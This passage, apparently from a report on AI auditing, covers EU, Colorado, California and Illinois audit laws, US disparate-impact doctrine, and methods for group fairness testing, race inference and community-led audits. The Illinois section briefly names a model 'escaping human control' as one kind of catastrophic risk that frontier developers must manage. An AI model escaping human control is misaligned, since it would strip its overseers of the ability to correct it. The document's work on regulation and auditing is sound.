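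If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend changes. The platform then has a month to report how it will carry them out, or to justify refusing and explain what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it and may remove confidential material from the public version, but the Commission and the national regulator get the full text. A negative opinion carries no automatic penalty, but the Commission can investigate the platform and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the act.

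### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, whatever the size of the company. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including software for selecting job applicants, scoring borrowers, grading students and deciding who receives public benefits. The *provider*, the act's term for the developer, must examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, test the system's accuracy, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets these requirements.

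For nearly every use in Annex III, Article 43 lets the provider do this check itself. Its staff review their quality-management system, compare the technical documentation with the act's requirements, and confirm that the design process and the plan for later monitoring match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. This amounts to a first-party audit, and the public never sees the evidence. The provider doesn't have to repeat the assessment every year, but must do a new one after a substantial modification.

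The rule is stricter for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Their providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official European standards or equivalent specifications. Otherwise they must use a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to do such assessments. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure for the product, which often involves a notified body too.

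The provider also makes the initial decision about whether its system is high-risk. It can claim an exemption for a system that performs only a narrow procedural task, for example, but not for one that profiles people. A tool that scores applicants on their work history would therefore remain high-risk.

Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must do their own assessment of how a system affects fundamental rights before first using it, and report the results to the authorities. An ordinary private employer that buys a hiring tool has no such duty, so the vendor's self-assessment may be the only assessment.

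None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but amendments that summer moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, they begin on 2 August 2028. The delay came partly because the technical standards were not ready, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary of the amendments by the law firm Orrick. The amendments also widen the permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias.

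The new date gives companies a reason to launch early. Orrick explains that an Annex III system already on the market by 2 December 2027 is exempt from the requirements unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A company could start selling a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and need no conformity assessment for years. If the tool is meant for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An auditor of such a tool should therefore establish when it first went on sale and what has changed since.

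The amendments also make the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company and of those built into very large platforms or search engines. The AI Office could therefore supervise a platform's AI features under the AI Act while an auditor reviews them each year under the Digital Services Act.

### Colorado gives up impact assessments

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to assess the impact of their systems. The law never took effect, and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it with reservations, signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. According to EPIC, a privacy group that regretted the change, the replacement dropped the duty of care, the risk-management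 programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

Colorado's new statute, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, healthcare or public services. Developers must tell deployers a tool's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limitations and how to monitor it. Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool. Both must keep records for at least three years.

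If an employer rejects an applicant with the help of a covered tool, she will receive a plain description of the decision and the tool's part in it within 30 days. She can ask for the tool's name and version and the sources of her data. If the data has the wrong dates for her last job, she can have them corrected, but she has no right to correct the score. She can also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the relevant evidence rather than simply accept the software's output, and must have the authority to overturn the decision.

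These provisions give an auditor some usable criteria. For example, an auditor could check how often reviewers overturn a rejection and whether they open the CV before deciding. But the applicant would not learn from the procedure whether the tool rejects women more often than men, and the deployer no longer has to find out.

Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). People can still sue under Colorado's separate laws against discrimination, and the court then divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault. The start date of 1 January 2027 depends on a lawsuit. The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and the court barred the attorney general from enforcing that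 law or its replacement until after a ruling on a preliminary injunction.

### California registers auditors without requiring audits

*Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires any company to be audited.

SB 813 creates a category of *independent verification organisations*, auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing them. The criteria must cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of the law's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents it as a voluntary framework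 for safety risks.

An early draft of SB 813 would have given companies a strong reason to take part. If someone sued over harm from a certified system, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that follows a recognised standard relevant evidence in such a case, but not conclusive.

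AB 1405 sets up a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A journalist who tests a website from outside does not examine internal controls and so probably doesn't need to register, but no court has interpreted the wording.

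The independence rules are more detailed than those in most audit frameworks. A registered auditor:

- may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would impair its judgement, though it may accept a reasonable fee;
- may not audit work that it designed, built or ran for the auditee;
- may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the auditee in the previous 12 months;
- may not let staff seek or negotiate a job with the auditee while they are auditing it.

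Licensed accountants can follow their own professional rules instead. Every report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any gaps in the auditor's access. Such a description would have helped readers of several audits that companies have advertised. But the auditor must give the report only to the auditee, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

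### Illinois requires safety audits of the largest developers

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. It begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies.

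The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these companies to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. Unfairly rejecting job applicants would not meet this definition, even if it affected a million people.

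The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material departures, and assesses its internal controls. Because the company writes its own framework, this is mostly a process audit. If the framework sets a lax threshold for dangerous capabilities, the company can still comply fully.

The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state. Illinois officials can request access to the report, but the company may redact that version too, for instance to protect trade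 secrets. By contrast, platforms must send European regulators the complete text.

A company may instead follow an equivalent federal law if the state recognises one. Congress has not passed such a law, but two members published a draft in June 2026 that would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year.

### Federal policy on unequal outcomes

American auditors who compare selection rates have relied on disparate impact doctrine, under which an employer can be liable for unequal outcomes without intending them. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Even if the employer proves that a practice is job-related and necessary, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

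On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, told the EEOC that its interpretation of this doctrine was unconstitutional. The office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. On its reading, unequal outcomes matter only as evidence that an employer probably discriminated on purpose.

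The opinion changes each step of a claim. It treats selection procedures as presumptively job-related, so an employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Claimants must prove that the practice itself, rather than an outside factor, caused the disparity. They must also produce specific evidence of an alternative that would work equally well.

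A CV-screening tool that marks down gaps in employment might advance 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. The employer might explain that people with gaps may have outdated skills. Under the Justice Department's reading of the statute, that explanation would probably be enough because it is plausible. Under the usual reading, the employer would need evidence that applicants with gaps do the job less well.

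An auditor who reports only the ratio of 0.70 has therefore done too little. Suppose the auditor removes the penalty and reruns the same CVs, and the tool now advances 44 women and still 50 men, a ratio of 0.88, while predicting job performance as well as before. The auditor has then found the feature that caused much of the gap and an alternative that works equally well. These findings would help a claimant under either reading and give an employer a reason to change the tool before anyone sues.

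The employer's reason for making the change also matters legally. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats even a neutral-looking change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that drops the penalty because gaps don't predict performance therefore faces less legal risk than one that adjusts the cut-off until the ratio reaches 0.8. The audit report should record evidence about the job as well as the disparity.

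A group of former EEOC leaders, including Burrows, published a rebuttal on 1 July. They pointed out that Title VII also forbids practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. They called disparate-impact law one of the few legal constraints that make employers check whether automated tools create unjustified barriers. The law firm Husch Blackwell, in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), advises employers to keep following the established test, because the opinion does not amend the statute or bind the courts.

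Federal enforcement has changed. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, even before the opinion the EEOC had planned to close almost all its disparate-impact cases, following a 2025 executive order. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. A year later, shortly before the withdrawal of its selection guidelines became public, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring companies to report their workers' race and sex (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The agency had used those figures for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. Some employers may now stop collecting them, which would leave auditors with less data to compare.

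State law, by contrast, gives employers reasons to keep testing for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Under California's employment regulations, a court can consider whether and how well an employer tested its tool for bias. A company that stops measuring outcomes because of the federal opinion could therefore weaken its defence in a state case. Within two weeks of the opinion, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion complicated employers' decisions about whether to keep testing.

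### Should the law require audits?

Supporters of compulsory audits usually compare them with financial audits, where approving false accounts can ruin the auditor. Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, collapsed after Enron's fraud was exposed. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, uses this example in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* to argue that AI auditors should have access to developers' internal systems. The developers OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that frontier models should undergo compulsory testing and auditing, as aircraft do.

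Opponents reply that accountants have shared rules and AI auditors do not. At a hearing on AB 1405 in July 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature. Its representative warned that a register without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and "will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's machine-written summary, *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors* (2025). In a joint letter, the Chamber and three technology associations also said that the field lacked the resources for complex audits.

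According to *SB 813* (2026), a July staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, no enacted California law requires independent audits of AI. Legislators had removed such requirements from bills on frontier models, companion chatbots and bias in healthcare software. The staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of agreed rules about who may audit and by what standards.

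Yet the Chamber also objected when SB 813 proposed a seven-member commission to write those standards, arguing that seven people could not have the expertise to cover healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Legislators dropped the commission. Under the final law, the state agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups, but it has to write criteria only for the auditors, not for the systems they examine.

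The Chamber's warning about distrust therefore still applies to the register. To join, an auditor pays a fee and describes its methods and its basis for claiming that they work. Registration involves no examination. The auditor must print its registration number on all advertising for covered audits, while the state's notice that registration is not an endorsement appears on a government website. A customer could easily take the number as a sign of quality. Registered auditors must follow recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

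The objection is less persuasive against audits in general. Complete standards could take a long time to develop if companies have no obligation that requires them. A legislature can require a narrow audit now, by specifying the measurement and the data the auditor must see, and leave broader judgements until there are better methods. Illinois instead told auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" in a field that has few of its own, so much will depend on what the first auditors accept as evidence.

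More requirements may follow soon. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing AI auditors, and Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If legislators require audits before anyone has agreed on the criteria, auditors will have to settle the criteria with the companies that pay them, as Pymetrics and its auditors did.

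## Deciding which groups to test and finding data on them

A fairness test usually compares groups, so the auditor has to decide which groups to compare and find out who belongs to them. An auditor can leave a group unrepresented by not naming it, having no data on it, or never asking its members what to look for. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. An employer that asks about disability on its application form may learn nothing because disabled applicants leave the question blank. If they all answered, the auditor could calculate their selection rate but might still not learn that the employer's online test doesn't work with a screen reader.

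### Where the categories come from

Auditors usually take their categories from a law, a census or an existing form. For example, American employers long reported the makeup of their workforce to the EEOC using two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories, and New York City's law on hiring tools uses the same list.

Broad labels lump together people whose experiences differ. The US government's 1997 standards counted people of Middle Eastern or North African descent as white until a 2024 revision gave them their own category. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) notes that Hawai'i has the highest proportion of multiracial residents of any state. Many Native Hawaiians have mixed ancestry, so an auditor there who used the label "two or more races" could not distinguish them from other multiracial residents.

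Auditors often do not test other characteristics at all, especially age, disability and gender identity. The case of Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, shows what this can conceal. Its analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and send employers a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 entries from 2017 to 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so an auditor who compared only those two figures would have found nothing wrong.

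The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's active workforce. An impact ratio could never reveal this, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell found the gap by comparing the candidates with an official labour survey. The records don't show whether older people never registered, analysts excluded them with the platform's age filter, or somebody removed them from the dataset before the audit.

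Non-binary candidates had a category, but it held only 285 entries. Of these, 3.5% reached a shortlist, compared with 11.9% for men, an impact ratio of about 0.3. No employer received any of them. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it rests on about ten shortlisted entries, and one person can account for several entries. Galdón-Clavell therefore calls the finding indicative.

The Barcelona dataset had no field for disability, so nobody could test for fairness to disabled people. Even where such a field exists, a yes-or-no answer groups together people who face different barriers. For example, a timed typing test may be no trouble for a deaf applicant but very hard for one with a tremor.

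### Why combinations matter

The audit of Pymetrics left out combinations of characteristics, and a simple example shows how much that can hide. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and a screening tool advances these numbers:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| White applicants | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Total | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

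Each sex and each race has a selection rate of 0.40, so both impact ratios are a perfect 1.0. Yet the rate for Black women is 0.30 against 0.50 for Black men, a ratio of 0.6, and white men do just as badly. Researchers call this pattern *fairness gerrymandering*, as Tomar (2025) explains in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*

The disparity was milder in Barcelona, where women aged 46 to 55 reached the shortlist 10.4% of the time and men of the same age 13.3%, a ratio of about 0.78. Among candidates aged 16 to 25, the ratio was 0.94.

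Testing combinations of attributes is difficult because each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, seven race categories and four age bands make 2 × 7 × 4 = 56 groups, and a yes-or-no question about disability would double that to 112. A company with 2,000 applicants would have an average of about 36 people in each of the 56 groups, and some groups would be empty.

An auditor can't say much about most of these groups, so it makes sense to concentrate on combinations there is reason to worry about. If a tool marks down career gaps, mothers in their thirties and forties are an obvious choice. The auditor should list these combinations before seeing any results. Otherwise it is too easy to report only the ones that look good, or only the ones that look bad.

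### Asking people, using records and guessing

Self-reports are usually the best evidence of someone's race, gender or disability. But job applicants may decline to provide them, often because they reasonably fear that the recruiter will see their answers. An auditor who respects that choice will have missing data, and the data are unlikely to be missing at random. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring algorithms, describes it as nearly impossible for people's willingness to share such data to be unrelated to who they are.

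The paper suggests reporting a range instead of a single figure. The screening tool that advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women had a ratio of women's rate to men's of 0.8. Suppose another 50 applicants declined to state their sex, and the tool advanced 20 of them. If those 20 were all women and the other 30 all men, the women's rate would be 60/120 and the men's 50/130, a ratio of 1.30. If the reverse were true, the rates would be 40/130 and 70/120, a ratio of 0.53. Neither extreme is likely, and an auditor who knows something about why people declined can narrow the range, but missing data on a fifth of the applicants is enough to leave the result in doubt.

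Making the question compulsory would get an answer from everyone, but it would override people who have good reasons not to answer, and some of them would answer falsely. It is better to explain what the data is for, keep the answers from recruiters, and publish the number of people who declined to answer and their selection rate.

*Third-party records*, such as personnel files, voter rolls or another agency's database, spare people from answering the same questions again. However, a record may be years old, use different categories or contain a clerk's guess. The auditor also has to match records to applicants, which can fail for people who have changed their names. Some organisations have no such records. US law, for instance, requires lenders to record the race of mortgage applicants but generally bars them from collecting it for other loans.

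Incomplete records can also be hard to interpret. Galdón-Clavell reports that 24% of records in Barcelona lacked gender and 14.5% lacked country of origin, but also lists more than 240,000 entries for men and more than 240,000 for women, which together make up nearly the whole dataset. It isn't clear how the 24% figure and these counts can describe the same records, so readers can't tell how much the missing data might have changed the results.

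The remaining option is *inference*, in which the auditor guesses people's race from their names and addresses. US regulators have used a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) in fair-lending cases. It starts with census figures on how common each race is among people with a given surname, then adjusts them for where people of each race live:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / the sum of the same product over all races

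Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. One of them lives in an area that is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's white residents and 4 in 10,000 of its Black residents. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black, so the probability that this person is Black is 1.6 / (0.6 + 1.6), or 73%. A later version of the method adds first names. Both versions assume that name and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is untrue wherever relatives live near one another.

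### How wrong inferred race can be

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured the error in inferred race for 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when they registered. The researchers assigned each voter the most probable race based on first name, surname and area, then compared it with the voter's own answer.

The labels were right for 81% of voters overall, but of the 433,825 voters who called themselves Black, only 65% received the label "Black" and 32% received the label "white". The paper gives an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters, but that is the share of people labelled Black who called themselves Black. An auditor who wants to know how many Black people the method misses needs the 65% figure.

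The researchers then tested how these errors affect an audit. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. When they used the race voters had reported themselves, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. When they used inferred race, the gap grew to $3.42. For Asian voters, it shrank from $2.04 to $1.77.

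The Black–white gap grew because the method's errors depend on where people live. It tends to give people the race that predominates in their neighbourhood, so it probably labelled many Black voters in cheaper, mostly white areas as white. That left a "Black" group concentrated in the expensive areas. This outweighed the usual effect of misclassification, in which white voters wrongly labelled Black pull that group's average towards the white average. On its own, that effect would have reduced the gap to $1.71. The premiums in this dataset varied only by place, age and sex, so location may have mattered more here than it would in an insurer's real prices. Even so, auditors can't assume that inferred race gives a cautious estimate of the gap.

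*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) cites earlier evidence that the accuracy of guessed race labels is only weakly related to the accuracy of the measured gap. An auditor might also use an arbitrary cut-off, such as counting someone as Black if the probability exceeds 50%, or only if it exceeds 80%. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found that the size of the error in the measured gap is sensitive to that cut-off.

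Inferring race also raises an ethical problem, because it assigns a race to people who may have chosen not to state one. An auditor with no alternative should at least ask a sample of people their race, check the guesses against their answers, and publish the error for each group.

### The EU's rule on sensitive data

European data protection law generally forbids organisations to process *special categories* of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Comparing ethnic groups, or disabled people with non-disabled people, therefore requires an exception, but comparing men with women or different age groups does not, because sex and age are not special categories. Inferring a protected characteristic from other data does not avoid the rule, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveals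 one can also count as sensitive.

The AI Act has an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It originally covered only the developers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened it in a new Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer may use sensitive data only "exceptionally" and only where this is strictly necessary, and it must meet six conditions:

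- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the developer documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
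- The developer's records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

Whether a developer meets the test of strict necessity depends on what it wants to find out. A developer could probably use invented CVs to check whether a CV-screening tool marks down Turkish names, without needing data on anyone's ethnic origin. But it would have to know which real applicants are of Turkish origin to check whether they get fewer interviews.

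Article 4a now gives the same permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to developers and deployers of other AI systems. The legislators reasoned that deployers can introduce bias too, and that tools outside the high-risk list, such as software that assesses permit applications, can also do harm. An employer can therefore test a hiring tool it has bought, but Article 4a doesn't require it to.

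Two of the safeguards could hinder auditors. Article 4a doesn't specify whether an outside auditor counts as one of the "other parties" who may not see the data. A cautious company might run the auditor's calculations itself and hand over only the totals, which the auditor would have to take on trust. Deleting the data protects applicants but prevents next year's auditor from rechecking this year's figures. The permission also doesn't supply data that is missing because people declined to answer.

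### How small is too small

Even with perfect data, an auditor can't learn much about a very small group. Suppose a tool's true selection rate is 0.40 for one group and 0.50 for the reference group, so the true impact ratio is 0.8. The auditor sees only the people who happened to apply. With *n* applicants from the group, the standard error of its selection rate is √(0.40 × 0.60 / *n*), and the measured rate will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time.

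For 20 people, the standard error is 0.110. The measured rate could easily be anything from 0.185 to 0.615, and dividing by 0.50 gives an impact ratio between 0.37 and 1.23. The same calculation for larger groups gives narrower ranges:

| People in the group | 95% range for the impact ratio |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37 to 1.23 |
| 36 | 0.48 to 1.12 |
| 200 | 0.66 to 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

It takes 100 times as many people to make the range ten times narrower. These figures are correct only if the reference group's rate is known exactly. That rate normally comes from a sample too, which makes the ranges wider.

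Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, worked out how bad a group's results must be before an auditor can rule out chance. If a system refuses half of all applicants, a group of ten would need at least nine refusals. If it refuses 90%, as a popular employer's tool might, a group of 35 would need 35 refusals. In any smaller group, even refusing everyone wouldn't rule out chance, so a finding of "no significant difference" means only that the auditor couldn't tell whether the system treated the group differently.

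Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and read chance differences as unfairness. An auditor who tests 56 groups at the usual 5% level should expect about three false alarms even if the tool treats everyone alike. Tomar showed how large this noise can be in models trained on US census data. When a correction narrowed the gap by race or by sex, results for combined groups got worse in 69.9% of cases, but rerunning the uncorrected model with a different random seed and sample produced the same pattern 55% of the time. The group that appears worst treated may also change from one run to the next.

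One remedy is to combine several years of data, or data from several employers who use the same tool, but this can hide changes. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, and a single average for the period would describe neither year. Matched pairs of invented applications avoid the problem, because the auditor can create as many as the test needs. Somebody still has to know what to vary in them, though, and the people affected often know best.

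### Audits led by the people affected

Eticas, an auditing organisation that Galdon-Clavell founded in Spain, developed a method for auditing systems together with the people they affect. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, divides the method into nine steps. In the first six, the auditors and the community choose a system, study its context, map who is involved, check what data they can lawfully get, form alliances and design the tests. Then they collect data, analyse it and write recommendations. The auditors contribute technical skill. Community members explain how the system behaves day to day, recruit participants and may supply data themselves, for example by using their right under European law to request a copy of the data a company holds on them.

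In Catalonia, Eticas worked with Iridia, a group that defends prisoners' rights, to audit RisCanvi, which estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Iridia identified people to interview, won their trust and helped interview them. Prisoners knew the least about the system, even though it affected their lives. Prison staff said they didn't know how it worked and didn't feel able to contradict its risk levels. A statistical test of the predictions could not have shown this, and it matters if the prison service relies on staff to catch mistakes.

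For another audit, Eticas needed people with Down syndrome to test Azul, a tool from Zurich Insurance that scans a customer's face and estimates age, smoking status and body mass index to price life insurance. Cedown Jerez, an organisation that had supported people with Down syndrome for years, recruited them. In a study of ride-hailing prices, still unfinished in January 2025, the auditors needed to know where Roma people in Spain lived. Official records were lacking, partly because many Roma people avoid government censuses, but the Fundación Secretariado Gitano had its own map.

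These cases are a good argument that some audits are impossible without the community's help. They are weaker evidence that audits done with that help find more, because the account comes from Eticas itself, gives few measured results, and doesn't compare the method with an ordinary audit of the same system.

### When ordinary users do the testing

Users sometimes start an audit themselves. In September 2020, people on Twitter noticed that the site's photo-cropping software seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. They posted pairs of faces in different positions to see which one the preview would show. Twitter replied that it had tested the software before release and found no evidence of racial or gender bias. Its researchers tested the software again and reported in 2021 that it did favour white people over Black people, and women over men. The company then largely stopped cropping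 photographs automatically.

*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) studied several cases in which users noticed something odd, discussed it, formed a theory and tested it. The paper suggests that such audits may work best when people with varied experiences take part together. But they are much less structured than expert audits, and *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) cites evidence that people's own encounters with prejudice strongly guide what they look for. That helps them find faults that experts don't think of, but nobody is responsible for checking for faults outside their experience.

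Better tools can make the process more systematic. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Michelle Lam and colleagues asked 17 people without technical training to audit software that detects toxic comments. Each person rated a small set of comments, and a model used those ratings to predict where that person would disagree with the software across a much larger set. The participants found problems that experts had already reported and some that had received little attention. For example, the software missed veiled hate and flagged slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed. *MonitrLLM* (2026) draws the lesson that communities can audit systems themselves instead of always relying on experts.

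Local knowledge matters most when an error looks harmless to outsiders. Zhao and colleagues held workshops with 22 public school teachers in Hawai'i, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. In one of their examples, a ChatGPT answer about Captain James Cook mentioned his welcome and his "tragic" death. Each sentence might pass a fact-check, but the answer left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. The teachers wanted tools that would trace where an answer came from and show whether it reflected a Western or a Native Hawaiian point of view.

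### Do participants speak for their group?

A few volunteers can't represent everyone who shares their identity, as researchers who run audits with volunteers acknowledge. In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) divided 16 queer participants at an AI conference into four groups. Each group had 30 minutes to look for harms in one kind of system, such as a therapy chatbot for queer teenagers or software that removes sexually explicit images. Participants asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and warned that such software could remove drag performers' pictures regardless of context. They also pointed out that a chatbot trained on therapists' transcripts could pick up old ideas of queerness as an illness.

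All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers didn't ask about their race, age or income. The researchers didn't compare their method with a technical audit, so they say they can't show that it finds harms such an audit would miss. The worksheets may also have steered the groups towards similar answers. A more basic limitation is that the participants produced a list of things worth testing by examining descriptions of imaginary systems, while an audit in the strict sense needs a real system.

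Whether the participants were typical hardly matters for that purpose. If a drag performer reports that a platform keeps removing her photographs, an auditor can upload similar pictures and check whether the platform removes them. The result doesn't depend on how many other performers share her opinions. The Twitter users who tested the cropping tool were right about it even though they were not a representative sample.

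The objection is much stronger when participants decide what is acceptable on behalf of others. The group that discussed therapy chatbots recognised that, for a teenager in a hostile home, a flawed chatbot might be better than no support. Such a teenager might give that point far more weight than a researcher at a conference would. The objection is also much stronger when participants find nothing wrong, since the people most affected may not have taken part. Working through an established organisation helps to reach people, but it can miss those who distrust the organisation or have never heard of it.

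Zhao and colleagues treat the choice of participants as a design decision. An auditor can recruit through several organisations, pay people for their time, record disagreements instead of averaging them, and use a survey to find out how common a reported problem is. The auditee should not choose the participants, because a company could invite its most satisfied users and then advertise that the community had approved its product.

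## Getting enough access to the system

Once auditors have decided which groups to compare, they need access to the system, and the kind of access they get limits the questions they can answer. One company might offer a web page that accepts one CV at a time, while another might hand over the model, its training data and the engineers' notes.

### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds two categories to black-box and white-box access. *Grey-box access* gives the auditor a limited view inside the model, such as the probability behind a decision. *Outside-the-box access* gives the auditor information about how the developer built the system and how people use it, and an auditor can have it without being able to run the model.

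Full white-box access includes a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and its *activations*, the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. It also lets the auditor retrain the model. For a tool that scores CVs, different kinds of access would answer different questions:

| What the auditor receives | A question it can answer | What it can't show on its own |
|---|---|---|
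| Decisions | Does the tool advance women less often than men? | Why it does so |
| Scores or probabilities | Would the gap change if the employer moved the cut-off? | What produced the scores |
| Activations and weights | Can the model infer an applicant's sex from a CV that doesn't state it? | Whether recruiters follow the tool's advice |
| Training data | Which groups are missing or rare? | How the finished model behaves |
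| Source code and documentation | What did the developer intend, and what has it already tested? | Whether the system works as described |
| Logs of past use | How often did recruiters overrule the tool? | How it would treat people who never applied |
| Staff interviews | Who chose the cut-off, and do staff follow the written policy? | Anything the staff don't know or won't mention |

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the system being audited. The auditor can try cases that haven't come up yet, and the same test works for any kind of model. The method also works better on software than on people, because an auditor can send a model 500 near-identical applications in an afternoon, while a landlord would become suspicious if 500 near-identical testers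 asked about the same flat.

### Trading access against queries and computing power

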